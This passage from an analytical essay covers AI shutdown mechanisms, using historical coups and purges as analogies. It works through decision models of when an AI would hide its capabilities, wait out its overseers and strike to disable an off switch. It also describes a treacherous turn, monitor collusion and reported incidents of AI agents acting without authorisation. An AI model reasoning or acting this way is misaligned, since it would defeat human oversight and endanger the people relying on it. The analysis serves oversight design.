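Disagreement can cause the same delay without manipulation. A developer may call an alarm false while a security agency considers it real, and each may have information the other lacks. A system acting to avoid shutdown could prolong the disagreement just by making the evidence ambiguous enough.

### One holder or several

Giving several people a shutdown switch protects against the failure of any one of them. Suppose each holder would order a shutdown in 80 per cent of real emergencies and a mistaken one in 1 per cent of years. If they judge independently, the group's rates of correct and mistaken shutdowns depend heavily on the rule for combining their decisions.

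| Who must order the shutdown | Real emergencies missed | Years with a mistaken shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 20% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.0001% |

An opponent has to block all three holders under the second rule, but only two under the third and one under the last. However, the second rule leads to about three mistaken shutdowns a century instead of one. If a shutdown always works and defeat is ten times as bad as a shutdown (a loss of 100 rather than 10), letting any one of the three holders act is better than requiring two when real emergencies come more often than about once in 30 years. If defeat is a hundred times as bad, that threshold drops to about once in 320 years.

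When several parties can each order a shutdown, the most alarmed one decides for everyone. Even if they all mean well and judge correctly on average, one of them will sometimes be badly wrong, and the chance of this rises with their number. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper of that name. They suggested that people who could act alone should give weight to the fact that others in the same position have chosen not to. If all the parties defer to one another this way, though, they may all fail to act in a real emergency.

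Aviation illustrates the case for giving several parties the power to order a shutdown, since each country can ban a type of aircraft from its own airspace. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the American regulator estimated that the fault, if not fixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a solution. A second one crashed on 10 March 2019. China grounded the planes the next day, and European regulators did so on 12 March. Boeing's chief executive telephoned President Trump to vouch for the aircraft, and the United States didn't ground it until 13 March. China's motives may have been mixed, since it was developing a rival airliner and had less to lose, but its decision was right and Boeing couldn't prevent it.

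Overseers can get some of both benefits by treating a pause differently from a long shutdown. Any one holder could stop a system for a few hours, but keeping it off longer would require a second holder to agree. To prevent a pause, an opponent would have to block every holder. It might instead try to provoke so many false alarms that people took the switches away from the holders.

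## The argument that a capable agent would act first

An AI system could pre-empt an exit by removing or defeating it before anyone uses it, for example by getting its overseers to give up their switches. Some researchers expect any sufficiently capable agent to try this, however harmless its goal looks. If they are right, an exit that has always worked on obedient systems may fail on the first system that foresees its use.

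The argument has four premises.

1. An agent can usually do more towards its goal while it is running than after a shutdown.
2. A capable agent can foresee that its overseers may shut it down.
3. Such an agent can find a way to disable the exit, or to hide its intentions until the exit no longer works.
4. Doing so serves its goal better than leaving the exit alone.

An agent that chooses whatever best serves its goal will therefore act before its overseers do. The argument requires only that the agent behave as if it were pursuing a goal, not that it be conscious or fear death.

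### The chess robot and the treacherous turn

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a robot built to play chess. The robot would try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more games. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, since more resources help with almost any goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) uses a similar robot to answer roboticists who reassure nervous onlookers by saying "We can always unplug it!"

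Stuart Russell's version of the argument, in *Human Compatible*, uses a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off on the way, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell expected the same of machines with "more or less" any definite objective. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, highlights the words "more or less", because an AI whose goal was to be shut down would be an exception.

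Conitzer also explains why the argument is a problem for capability tripwires, which are plans to shut a system down once it becomes dangerously capable. Overseers have to discover that the system has reached that point before it can prevent the shutdown, and they may discover it too late.

Overseers might see no resistance before the AI acts. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Until then, its developers have good evidence that smarter systems are safer, because better driverless cars crash less often and the AI itself behaves better in each test.

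The AI need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money. Later it becomes capable enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. No test of the earlier system could have uncovered this plan, because it did not exist yet.

### When striking is better than carrying on

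A simple model shows when an agent would gain by acting first. Let s be the chance that a strike against the exit succeeds now, and W the value of winning to the agent. If it leaves the exit alone, let r be the chance of a shutdown and K the value of continuing under oversight. Assume that a failed strike and a shutdown are both worth nothing to it. The agent strikes when

s × W > (1 − r) × K

With s = 0.05, W = 100 and K = 10, striking is worth 5. Carrying on is worth 8 if r is 0.2, so the agent waits, but only 4 if r is 0.6, so it strikes. The agent switches from waiting to striking at r = 0.5. Overseers who become more willing to shut the agent down can therefore provoke an attack.

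They can also make an attack less attractive. If continuing under oversight were worth 20 instead of 10, the agent would wait even at r = 0.6. It would also wait if winning were worth only 20, as it might be for an agent with a modest goal it could largely achieve under supervision.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out a version in which the risk of shutdown recurs. The agent earns one unit of reward at each step and faces a chance p of shutdown each time. It values a reward one step away at a fraction γ of a reward now, so a γ close to 1 means a patient agent. A takeover uses up one step and some further amount C, and afterwards nobody can shut the agent down. Taking over is better when

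C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The first term on the right is the value of all later rewards after a takeover, and the second is the value of continuing under oversight. An agent with γ = 0.99 that faces a 1 per cent risk at each step would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to remove the risk. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, it would give up only about 3.7. With γ = 0.5, even at a 50 per cent risk, it would refuse a takeover that required giving up only the present step's reward, because it gives too little weight to later rewards.

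Saklakov concludes that a patient agent has a strong incentive to fight even when the risk of shutdown is small, but the model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. With a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, carrying on is worth 50.25 to the agent with γ = 0.99, and a successful takeover is worth 99. If a failed attempt would leave the agent with nothing, it should attempt a takeover only when the chance of success is above about 51 per cent, even if the attempt itself uses no resources.

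### Why a patient agent might wait

An agent that is too weak to strike today may be strong enough in a few months. Saklakov notes that the analysis becomes more complex if waiting improves the agent's chances. Suppose the chance of success starts at 5 per cent and doubles every month until it reaches 80 per cent, then rises to 90. The agent decides in advance how long to wait, and each month its overseers may shut it down for other reasons. The table ignores the small value of the agent's ordinary work while it waits. Winning is worth 100, so each figure in the last two columns is both the value of the plan and the percentage chance that it works.

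| Months before striking | Chance of success if still running | Plan's value with a 20% monthly risk of shutdown | Plan's value with a 60% monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 20.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 32.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 90% | 29.5 | 0.9 |

At the lower risk, the agent does best by waiting four months. During that time it behaves exactly like an agent that would never strike, so overseers can learn very little from its good behaviour. While its chance of success doubles each month, waiting another month improves its prospects as long as the monthly risk of shutdown is below 50 per cent.

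At the higher risk of shutdown, the agent attacks immediately, but its chance of winning is 5 per cent instead of about 33. Frequent shutdowns still provoke an attack in this example, but they make overseers much safer by forcing it to come early. That is a reason for overseers not to let the simpler model discourage them from shutting the agent down. A failed attack could still do a lot of damage, and the conclusion would change if the agent's chances of winning were no longer improving.

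The table also shows how much an agent can gain by hiding its abilities. If showing them would raise the monthly risk from 20 to 60 per cent, hiding them raises the value of the agent's best plan from 5 to almost 33. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, proves a related result. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs are not too common. Let V be the value to the AI of continuing, and η the chance that a test catches it hiding its capability. If the AI loses less than (1 − η) × V by hiding, then every highly capable AI hides in every stable outcome where each type of AI follows a fixed strategy. For example, if V = 10 and the test catches half of the AIs that hide, a highly capable AI would accept any loss below 5 to appear weak.

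An AI that shares its overseers' goals may also hide its abilities to avoid being shut down, because it could do more good for them by continuing to run. Discovering that a system has hidden its abilities does not, then, prove that its goals are bad. For this reason, Mohseni advises against basing a decision to halt on capability alone. If-then commitments are less exposed to this problem because they usually call for more safeguards instead of a shutdown. But an agent would still have a reason to score badly if those safeguards would stop it from pursuing its goals.

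### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

A fight would be risky for the agent and damaging for its overseers, so both might do better by making a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states don't always make such deals. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. One has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. On average, a war would leave the weaker state with 20 and the stronger with 60. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 is better for both. A good chance of winning therefore doesn't explain a war, because the stronger state could use that advantage to demand a larger share without fighting.

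Fearon found two convincing explanations. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. In 1904 Russia's leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, so they made no real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance of winning if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a plan to exploit them. It couldn't use this knowledge in the negotiations because the Russians would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining the plan might have ruined it. Similarly, an AI that had found a flaw in its off switch could prove its strength only by revealing the flaw, which its overseers would then repair.

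The other explanation is a commitment problem, which means that the two sides cannot trust each other to keep their promises later. Suppose the weaker state's chance of winning will soon rise from 30 to 80 per cent. The stronger state can expect 60 from a war now but only 10 from a war later, so its rival will eventually need to offer it only slightly more than 10 to avoid war. The rising state would promise 60 for ever to avoid an attack today, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. Unless the rising state can hand over enough in advance, the declining state fights now. Fearon writes that the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept", and not necessarily an attack.

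A first-strike advantage can also create a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose an AI would win half the conflicts it started and a tenth of those its overseers started, and each side would lose the equivalent of 15 per cent of the stakes by fighting. The AI would need at least 35 per cent of the stakes to give up the chance of a first strike, and the overseers would need at least 75 per cent, which together is more than the total available. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, they did not reason that one side would always have to attack. He thinks it more likely that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle.

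In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that both of Fearon's problems would be unusually severe between people and AI systems. Nobody knows how to estimate either side's chance of victory from an AI's test scores, and the two have never fought a war that could serve as a guide. People may also be so sure that AI will always obey that they don't see it as a party to bargain with. Meanwhile AI systems would keep getting stronger through more computing power and data, sudden jumps in ability, and their own work on better AI.

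An off switch is especially hard to bargain over because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands. One of the main reasons was that the Finns believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. The Winter War followed, although both sides had clearly wanted to avoid it.

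People are the declining side in this comparison, so the commitment problem gives them a stronger reason than the AI to act first. A rising AI gains by waiting, as in the table, unless it expects its overseers to strike. In Saklakov's analysis, where both sides know each other's incentives, peace cannot last if the AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover. Either the AI attacks or people, expecting an attack, shut it down.

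A shutdown of this kind can waste something valuable to both sides. In Mohseni's model, people halt an AI when they expect a later agreement to leave them worse off than halting would. A different division of the gains might have left both sides better off, but people cannot trust the AI to keep to it once it is strong. A binding promise made early would solve the problem, but the AI might later outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such arrangements while people can still halt the development of more capable systems.

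Goldstein applies the comparison with war only to AI systems about as powerful as people. Much weaker systems pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. An AI that could get what it wanted without taking anything from people might also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this objection for people who care only about their standard of living. If they also want to be able to correct the AI, they and the AI still disagree about the off switch.

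### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The premise that staying in operation serves most goals has some mathematical support. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and four colleagues, studies agents that choose the best possible actions in a simplified world with a fixed set of states. Suppose such an agent can either enter an "off" state and stay there, or go through a door that leads to three other places where it could stay. If each of the four final states has a random value, "off" will be the most valuable a quarter of the time, so the agent will go through the door the other three-quarters of the time. If the door led to 99 places, the agent would choose "off" one time in a hundred.

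The theorems extend this example to any assignment of values to states and all the ways of swapping those values. If the world has a suitable symmetry and the agent cares enough about the distant future, most of the resulting goals favour the choice that keeps more final states available. Shutdown usually keeps only one. Saklakov calls the exceptions a "measure-zero minority", meaning that a randomly chosen goal would have no chance of being one. This overstates the result, since a quarter of goals are exceptions in the four-state example.

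Even if 99 in 100 possible goals favoured resisting shutdown, it would not follow that a real system has a 99 per cent chance of resisting, because developers don't choose goals at random. They train and select systems for usefulness, and may well end up with one of the exceptions. The theorems also concern agents that choose perfectly, while trained networks make mistakes and may not pursue reward at all. Turner later argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward shapes a network during training but need not become its goal.

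Another difficulty is that the world continues after a shutdown. A robot that wants a forest to grow may not care whether it is still running once it has planted the trees. There are many possible futures in which the robot is off, and some serve its goal as well as any it could bring about by staying on. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they are biased towards choices that leave more choices open later and towards keeping their present desires, but he found no bias towards self-preservation. He concluded that these results only weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

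Under the theorems' assumptions, ordinary planning can lead a machine to resist shutdown even if no one gave it a survival instinct. How likely a particular AI is to resist depends on what its training produced, which the theorems don't cover.

### Lasting goals and the ability to act on them

An agent needs a goal that lasts for months if it is to wait months before striking. Today's models often work on one task for hours or days, and their instructions change from one task to the next. Like the coffee robot, such a model might resist interruption because its current task gives it a reason to keep running. But it has no obvious reason to hide its abilities during one task in order to win a conflict during another.

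In Saklakov's model, an agent that faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, and loses only one step by taking over, would need a discount factor γ above about 0.91 for takeover to be worthwhile. That means looking roughly eleven steps ahead. An agent working on an afternoon's task looks that far ahead if each step is a minute, but if each step is a month, the agent needs a goal that extends over most of a year.

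The events before the Hugging Face break-in don't settle whether present systems have such goals. OpenAI's agents left signs of unauthorised activity over two months, but similar tests may have repeatedly triggered similar behaviour. A single aim that persisted across many unrelated jobs would be much stronger evidence of a lasting goal. It could persist without continuous memory, because all copies of a model have the same weights, and training could have given them all the same tendency. For commercial reasons, companies are also trying to build agents that can work on a project for longer, which may remove this weakness in the argument.

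An agent may also foresee a shutdown without being able to prevent it, just as a prisoner may know exactly when the guards will come and still be unable to leave. Omohundro's claim that there are "a million ways to get around constraints" was about software barriers that stop a system from improving itself, and it is less convincing when applied to a cable that someone has physically removed. In the strike-or-wait model, an agent with perfect foresight and no means of acting has s = 0 and never strikes.

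However, an agent may not need much ability to prevent a shutdown. Copying its weights to another building or persuading one official to wait could be enough. An agent that can foresee a shutdown but can't yet prevent it would also gain the most from concealing its intentions. Overseers have time to act during this stage, but they are safe only if they use it.

### Exits outside the agent's reach

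An agent can't disable an exit that it doesn't know about or can't reach. Suppose it believes that a strike would succeed half the time, but a hidden exit would defeat nine in ten of the strikes that would otherwise succeed, so its real chance is 5 per cent. With W = 100, K = 10 and r = 0.2, the agent values a strike at 50 and carrying on at 8, so it strikes. If it had known about the exit, it would have valued the strike at 5 and carried on.

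Overseers can therefore hide an exit to defeat an attack or reveal it to deter one, but they can't do both with the same exit, much as Japan couldn't reveal its war plan and still rely on surprise. They could keep one exit public and another secret.

Keeping the exit secret would be hard. People have to build it, maintain it and practise using it, and they leave plans and messages that an AI working inside the company may be able to read. If they skip the practice to protect the secret, they may discover too late that the exit doesn't work, as the staff at the Salem reactor did when its automatic switches stuck. An agent could also assume there are exits it doesn't know about, and wait until it had copies in enough places to survive one.

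An exit that the agent knows about but can't reach avoids some of these problems. Examples include a valve that only a person on site can turn and a foreign government's ability to attack a data centre. The agent can still try to influence the people who control these exits.

### Weak systems that try too soon

The first systems to attack their overseers might be too weak to succeed. In the table, an agent that strikes immediately wins 5 per cent of the time, so there would be an average of 19 failed attempts for every successful one. These failures would give overseers plenty of warning before a system could win. Developers also replace their models often, which has much the same effect as a high monthly risk of shutdown, so waiting would usually be too risky for an agent that cared about its own survival.

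The prospect of being replaced may not push an agent to act early if it cares only about its goal. Bostrom points out that an AI might accept its own shutdown if it expected its developers to build a successor with a similar goal. It could even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it believed they had learned something important and trusted the next system more. AIs could then keep waiting through several generations of models.

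Warnings also help only if people act on them. Conitzer gives an informal proof that a design with a built-in desire for shutdown would be safe. The proof assumes that developers test a system of intermediate ability before building a dangerous one, and that they stop building stronger systems if the test gives a warning. A large jump in capability would make the first assumption false, and competition could make the second false. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a correct alert, two weeks before OpenAI's models broke into another company.

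A failed attempt can mislead developers even if they take it seriously. They may train the next model until the attempts stop, which could remove the bad goal or only the habit of acting on it too early. Both results would look the same in ordinary tests.

### Rival AI systems

An AI that attacked its overseers might also have to defeat other AIs. Several companies run highly capable models, and overseers could use some of them to watch the rest. A rival with different goals would have reason to expose the attacker, because it could not pursue those goals if the attacker took control. This could keep the chance of a successful attack low even for a system far more capable than any person.

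But rivalry can also make an agent hurry. If it expects a stronger system to appear next month, its own chances of success may soon fall, and it gains nothing by waiting. People would then face an earlier attack by a weaker system, which is better for them than a later attack by a stronger one but still dangerous.

Rival AI systems might not side with people either. Copies of one model may share a goal, and different models could agree to divide what they took. Goldstein argues that AI systems would not need a common government to fight a war, since badly coordinated groups have often fought guerrilla and civil wars. Divided systems might be easier to defeat, but they would be harder to negotiate with because no one could make a promise on behalf of them all.

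Mohseni's model shows how AI monitors can fail as a group. Suppose well-behaved systems leave 10 per cent of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything and use the extra to spread. If all the monitors were well-behaved, they would take away 40 per cent of a misaligned system's resources on average, far more than it gained by misbehaving. But if overseers draw the monitors from the same population, and misaligned monitors report nothing, the average penalty falls as misaligned systems spread. Once misaligned systems make up more than 75 per cent of the population, they take over. If well-behaved systems left 30 per cent to people, the tipping point would be only 25 per cent.

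Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. A company could use a competitor's models, though these may share the same faults because many developers train on similar data with similar methods. Human monitors would be more independent, but they may not be able to follow what the most capable systems are doing.

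## Historical cases of striking before being cut off

Rulers have often depended on soldiers who could overthrow them, and some have tried to disarm those soldiers first. These cases are closer to overseeing a stronger subordinate than the foreign wars described earlier are, because the rulers paid the troops, gave them orders and needed their protection.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) examines the basic problem that an army strong enough to protect a state can also seize it. A ruler can accept that danger, or keep the army weak and risk defeat by someone else. Between 1945 and 2002, coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships.

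McMahon and Slantchev think the usual version of the dilemma overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. Suppose a general values ruling at 1 and his present position at 0.5, a coup would succeed 80 per cent of the time, and attempting it subtracts 0.1 from his payoff. If he would defeat the foreign enemy half the time, a coup is worth 0.30 to him (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1) and loyalty is worth 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). If he would defeat the enemy only a quarter of the time, a coup is worth 0.10 and loyalty 0.125, so he stays loyal. A ruler who knows that the foreign threat is serious can therefore arm the general more heavily. In support, they cite two studies that found coups less likely during wars and international crises.

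The danger of a coup returns when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the threat gives the general enough troops to stage a coup, while one who underestimates it keeps the army loyal but loses the war. Governments may face the same problem if they give AI systems more power to keep up with a rival country. If an AI system also wrote the assessments of that rival, it would know more about the rival than the government did.

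### When rulers purge and when officers strike

Dismissing dangerous officers gives them a reason to act while they still can. President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The rest of the army remained intact, and officers ignored the new chief's orders. Within 17 hours they had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

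Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers avoid provoking a coup by purging officers who are temporarily weak. Suppose a coup would succeed 10 per cent of the time now and 40 per cent of the time next year. A purge takes time to work because dismissed officers keep their followers at first. The officers still do better by waiting if the purge would reduce next year's chance to 15 per cent, but they should strike now if it would reduce it to 5 per cent. The ruler can therefore safely weaken them until next year's chance is as low as today's. Officers who are already at their strongest have no reason to accept any purge, since it would leave them with a worse chance next year than they have now.

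Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, using news reports to identify purges of people with access to armed force. Purges occurred in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Leaders who had just taken power in a coup were less likely than other new leaders to be overthrown in one, probably because their success had shown waverers how much support the new leaders had. They were also more likely to purge, and this difference lasted about five years. More generally, purges were more common and reached higher ranks when the risk of a coup was below the country's usual level.

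Nobody can observe the risk of a coup directly, so Sudduth estimated it from factors such as economic growth and military spending. News reports may miss quiet dismissals, and Sudduth left out ten countries, including North Korea, for lack of information. Purges and coups still tended to go together in authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2004. Some rulers may have misjudged when to purge, or unstable countries may have had more of both.

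How a ruler removes an officer also affects the risk of retaliation. Political Violence at Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* reports that imprisonment was the most common method in 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020. Imprisonment is less likely than execution to provoke violence from other members of the regime, and it keeps the victim from plotting revenge, which demotion or exile may not do. Removing some of an AI agent's permissions while leaving it running with the rest resembles demotion.

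Sudduth's reasoning also applies to the strike-or-wait model, in which an AI's chance of success rose from 5 to 80 per cent in four months. If overseers imposed limits that cut the later figure to 10 per cent, the system would still have no reason to attack today, as long as it didn't expect further limits or an early shutdown. It is safest to restrict such a system while it is weak, although that is also when its owner sees the least need for limits.

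### Selim III and the Janissaries

The Janissaries were the Ottoman sultans' standing infantry. By the late eighteenth century they fought poorly against European armies but could still defeat their own government. *The Ottoman Empire in the Age of Revolutions* lists 19 uprisings in Istanbul between 1622 and 1826. Soldiers led most of these uprisings, and six of the 19 deposed the sultan.

Selim III, who became sultan in 1789, failed to persuade the Janissaries to adopt European weapons and tactics, so he built a separate army. *The Origins of Ottoman Military Reform* (Shaw, 1965) describes how it began in secret in 1792, training ten miles north of Istanbul so that it wouldn't alarm the Janissaries before it could defend itself. But a large army needs money and recruits, and within a year it had official approval and its own treasury. By the end of Selim's reign it had almost 25,000 men,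 and the Janissaries had had about 14 years to see that it might replace them.

Selim received a clear warning a year or two before his fall. When he tried to recruit in the Balkans for his new army, local strongmen captured Edirne and threatened to march on Istanbul. He sent the troops away and appointed the Janissaries' leader as grand vizier, his chief minister. His opponents could reasonably conclude that he would not use the new army against them.

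On 25 May 1807, auxiliary troops at the forts on the Bosporus rebelled because of a rumour that Sultan Selim III would make them wear the new army's uniform. Janissaries, gunners and civilians joined them on the way into the city. Selim abolished the new army and let the rebels kill eleven of his officials, but they deposed him anyway on 29 May. İstanbul Tarihi's *Istanbul During the Events of 1807 and 1808* puts the death toll at only 15.

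Shaw blames Selim's lack of courage and believes the new army could easily have dispersed its opponents at Edirne. *The Ottoman Empire in the Age of Revolutions* traces the uprising to economic hardship, rivalry among officials and popular anger at the government, and rejects the usual picture of reactionaries defeating a reformer. Istanbul might therefore have been harder than Edirne, because Selim's troops might have had to fight much of the city.

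In the next attempt, being willing to fight was apparently not enough. In 1808 a new grand vizier, Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, revived Selim's army under another name. The Janissaries attacked that November. The new troops fought back and warships shelled the city, but the vizier died and his army did not survive him. Fires destroyed thousands of houses. The new sultan, Mahmud II, kept his throne partly because he had his deposed predecessor killed, which left the rebels no other adult prince to replace him with.

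### Muhammad Ali and Mahmud II

Muhammad Ali, who became the Ottoman viceroy of Egypt in 1805, had a similar problem with the Mamluks, a military caste that had long dominated the country. According to Rawi Publishing's *Coffee with the Pasha*, there were about 2,500 of them, and they collected the taxes as well as having military power.

Several hundred Mamluks, including most of their leaders, attended a ceremony at the Cairo citadel at Muhammad Ali's invitation. History Today's *The Mamelukes are massacred in Egypt* gives the date as 1 March 1811. The Mamluks left in a procession along a narrow road between high walls. According to *Muhammad Ali's rise to power*, the troops escorting them learned of the order to kill them only once they were trapped there. Few people could have betrayed the plan, and the Mamluks had no warning. Most of their leaders died within hours. Muhammad Ali's men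 then hunted down others in the provinces, though about a thousand escaped south to Nubia.

Mahmud II could not have done the same to the Janissaries. *Sultan Mahmud II's New Ottoman Army* (1971) points out that the Mamluks were an alien caste imposed on Egyptian society, whereas the Janissaries had spread into other parts of Ottoman society. Many Janissaries had trades and families in Istanbul. An AI system that does the work of hospitals, banks and shops would be more like the Janissaries than the Mamluks.

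Mahmud waited 18 years after the fighting of 1808. During that time he appointed loyal commanders, won over senior clergy and built up the artillery. A French observer reported that the palace had secretly stored 50,000 muskets. In late May 1826 Mahmud proposed that each of the 51 Janissary companies in the capital supply 150 men for a new force with European training. About 140 Janissary officers signed the agreement.

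Training began on 12 June, and the Janissaries rebelled on the night of the 14th. The next day, loyal gunners broke down the gate of their barracks and set the building on fire. Contemporary estimates of the dead in Istanbul range from under a thousand to about 8,000, including the many the government executed afterwards. Mahmud abolished the corps.

Turhan (2001), in *The Abolition of the Janissary Army and Its Reflections*, concludes from Ottoman archives that this was the result of long planning. Mahmud's intentions are less certain, because no private account by him survives. He may have hoped that the Janissaries would accept his proposal, which would have given him better soldiers. If they rebelled, he could fight them with the clergy's support and guns already in place. They had several weeks' notice of the reform but apparently didn't realise how well he had prepared for a rebellion.

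Mahmud took longer to win outside the capital. He waited about a year before moving against some provincial towns, and Bosnia openly defied the abolition. Sunar finds that Mahmud still feared Janissary plots and told his officials to watch for them. He also had too few trained soldiers to replace the corps in a foreign war. Russia attacked in 1828, and its army reached Edirne the following year.

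### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

In 1941, the United States cut off supplies to Japan, which was the weaker side. The United States made more than ten times as much steel as Japan and had provided about four-fifths of Japan's oil.

In late July 1941, when Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Japan then needed American licences to pay for oil, and officials did not grant them. Britain imposed similar restrictions, as did the Dutch authorities who controlled the oilfields of the East Indies.

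Japan had about two years' worth of oil in storage. On 31 July 1941 the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that the oil would last only 18 months in a war. He argued for striking soon, though he was not sure that Japan could win. Japanese planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944, because the Americans were building more ships. Each month of waiting therefore worsened Japan's chances in a war and made peace harder to bear.

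Japan's leaders set a deadline for negotiations, which broke down largely over American demands that Japan withdraw from China. On 7 December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering while Japanese forces seized the East Indies. The attack killed about 2,400 Americans but missed the aircraft carriers and the fuel tanks. Japan captured the oilfields within months. American submarines and aircraft later sank most of Japan's tankers, and Japan surrendered in 1945.

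Historians disagree about how much the embargo mattered. Jeffrey Record argues that it left Japan to choose between war and submission. Others point out that Japan's leaders had approved a southward advance on 2 July, even at the risk of war with the United States, and that Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had been working on the Pearl Harbor plan since the start of the year. But governments prepare many plans they never use. The embargo explains the timing of the attack better than Japan's desire for an empire.

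Historians also disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. Irvine Anderson argued that officials turned a flexible freeze into a total one. Waldo Heinrichs thought Roosevelt was deliberately firm, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If Anderson is right, the United States took the step most likely to provoke a war without a clear decision by its president.

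The embargo was a slow way to stop an opponent, since Japan's oil reserves gave it a deadline and time to prepare. Ending the sale of new chips to an AI company would also be slow, because the chips it already had could run for years. Cutting the power to a site without backup generators would give a system there no time to prepare.

### What overseers could copy

The cases differ in four respects that seem to have affected the outcome.

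| Case | Secrecy | Substitute | Speed | Single blow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim III, 1807 | Lost within about a year | Almost 25,000 men, whom he didn't use | Rebels deposed him in five days | None attempted |
| Muhammad Ali, 1811 | Kept until the Mamluks were trapped | His own troops | Most leaders dead within hours | Reached most leaders, but about 1,000 Mamluks escaped |
| Mahmud II, 1826 | Reform public, preparations partly hidden | Enough loyal troops for Istanbul, too few for a foreign war | One day in the capital | Broke the corps in Istanbul, but not in the provinces |
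| Japan, 1941 | Target and date hidden | Oilfields it had yet to capture | Just over four months after the freeze | Missed the carriers and fuel tanks |

Four cases can't show which of these advantages mattered most, and people remember them because they ended dramatically. Abandoned plots left fewer records, and government chroniclers wrote much of the history of 1826. The differences in ability were also small, as in the foreign wars. No Janissary officer, for example, could read every letter in the palace.

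Overseers who can't keep their preparations secret from an AI system could do what Mahmud did and hide only what the preparations are for. Maintenance shutdowns are as normal in a data centre as artillery is in an army. If overseers regularly stopped every copy of a model for ordinary reasons, the system would have trouble telling which shutdown was meant to be permanent. Regular shutdowns would also show whether the shutdown procedure worked.

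Overseers who keep a fallback model ready already have a substitute for the one they shut down. A ruler who defeats his guards before he can replace them may be left vulnerable, as Mahmud was in his war with Russia.

Overseers can usually stop a machine much faster than they can decide to stop it. Mahmud had decided who would command and what his allies would do before the Janissaries rebelled, so he needed only one council meeting on the day of the revolt.

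One attack in Istanbul was enough for Mahmud because the Janissaries in the provinces couldn't replace the men lost there. But one surviving copy of an AI model could replace all the others if it found enough chips, so overseers couldn't safely leave any copies to deal with later.

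## Designing agents that accept shutdown

Overseers wouldn't need to hunt for surviving copies of a model if every copy stopped when they asked. Some researchers have therefore tried to design agents that have no reason to prevent shutdown.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe an agent that would tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and would not deceive or manipulate them. It would repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any agents it built would behave the same way. They thought it unwise to build an agent that wants to resist and then try to block every way it could. For example, a penalty for deception gives such an agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty doesn't cover.

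### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to help a person but is unsure what the person wants. The robot is considering an action. It can act immediately, bypassing the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

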